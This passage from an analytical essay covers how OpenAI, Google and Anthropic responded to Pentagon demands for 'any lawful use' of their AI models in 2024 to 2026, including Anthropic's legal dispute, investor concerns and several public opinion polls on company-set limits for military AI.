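This explanation fails for 2024. OpenAI dropped its ban and agreed to work with Anduril under the Biden administration. In July 2025 Anthropic said that its earliest federal deployments were in national security and had begun more than a year before, so they also began under Biden. His administration encouraged this work, but there is no sign that it threatened companies that stayed out. Some companies may have expected Trump to win and wanted good relations with him, but that could not explain why OpenAI dropped its ban ten months before the election.

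Pressure explains much more of what happened in 2026. Hegseth made the "any lawful use" clause compulsory in January, and by February three of the four companies with prototype agreements had accepted such terms. OpenAI accepted them for GenAI.mil before the Pentagon punished Anthropic, so the punishment cannot have been its reason. Google signed its classified agreement about eight weeks after Anthropic's designation and may well have had that in mind.

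Anthropic gave up the least, although it was under the most pressure. The damage went well beyond lost Pentagon sales. Its finance chief, Krishna Rao, told the court that the company had raised more than $60 billion from investors, compared with just over $5 billion in revenue since it began selling its models. He feared that the government's hostility would scare off the investors it needed to train new models. The Times of India's *Anthropic takes US government to court* reports that one investor told him the Pentagon had contacted several companies in the investor's portfolio about their use of Claude. Rao's declaration suggests that a government's hostility threatens an AI company more than the loss of its contracts does.

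Amodei apologised for the tone of a memo he had sent to staff after the talks collapsed, but he kept both red lines. In October the company was still warning investors that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the court cases ended (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*). By then it had plenty of money to hold out, but it had refused in February, when it still depended heavily on investors.

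Voters gave the government only limited support. For ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), the polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 1,976 American adults on 25 February 2026, the day before Amodei's public refusal. 53% thought AI companies should be allowed to restrict how others used their technology, including for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, while only 29% thought they should have to give the military full access. Republicans were less sure than Democrats. Among Republicans who had heard of the dispute, 44% called penalising Anthropic necessary and 39% called it overreach, according to an ITIF memo (2026).

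Other polls found similar results. The campaign group Demand Progress (2026) polled 1,251 likely voters from 6 to 8 March, and 53% said the government should not be able to compel companies to provide unrestricted access for military operations. *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (Change Research, 2026) found that nearly half of the 1,541 registered voters surveyed later that week sided with Anthropic over Hegseth.

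People were more enthusiastic about limits when the question did not mention companies. On the same days as the Demand Progress poll, Morning Consult (2026) asked 2,200 adults whether the military should "implement safeguards" against using AI for domestic mass surveillance and for "fully autonomous weapons with no human oversight". Of those asked, 43% said "definitely", 23% said "probably" and 18% said no. The question was worded in a way that encourages a yes, and the poll's sponsor, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), wants such rules. In the summer of 2025, the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation surveyed 1,202 adults and found majority support in both parties for an international treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons. Many Americans apparently agree with Anthropic about the limits and with the Pentagon that a company is not the best body to set them.
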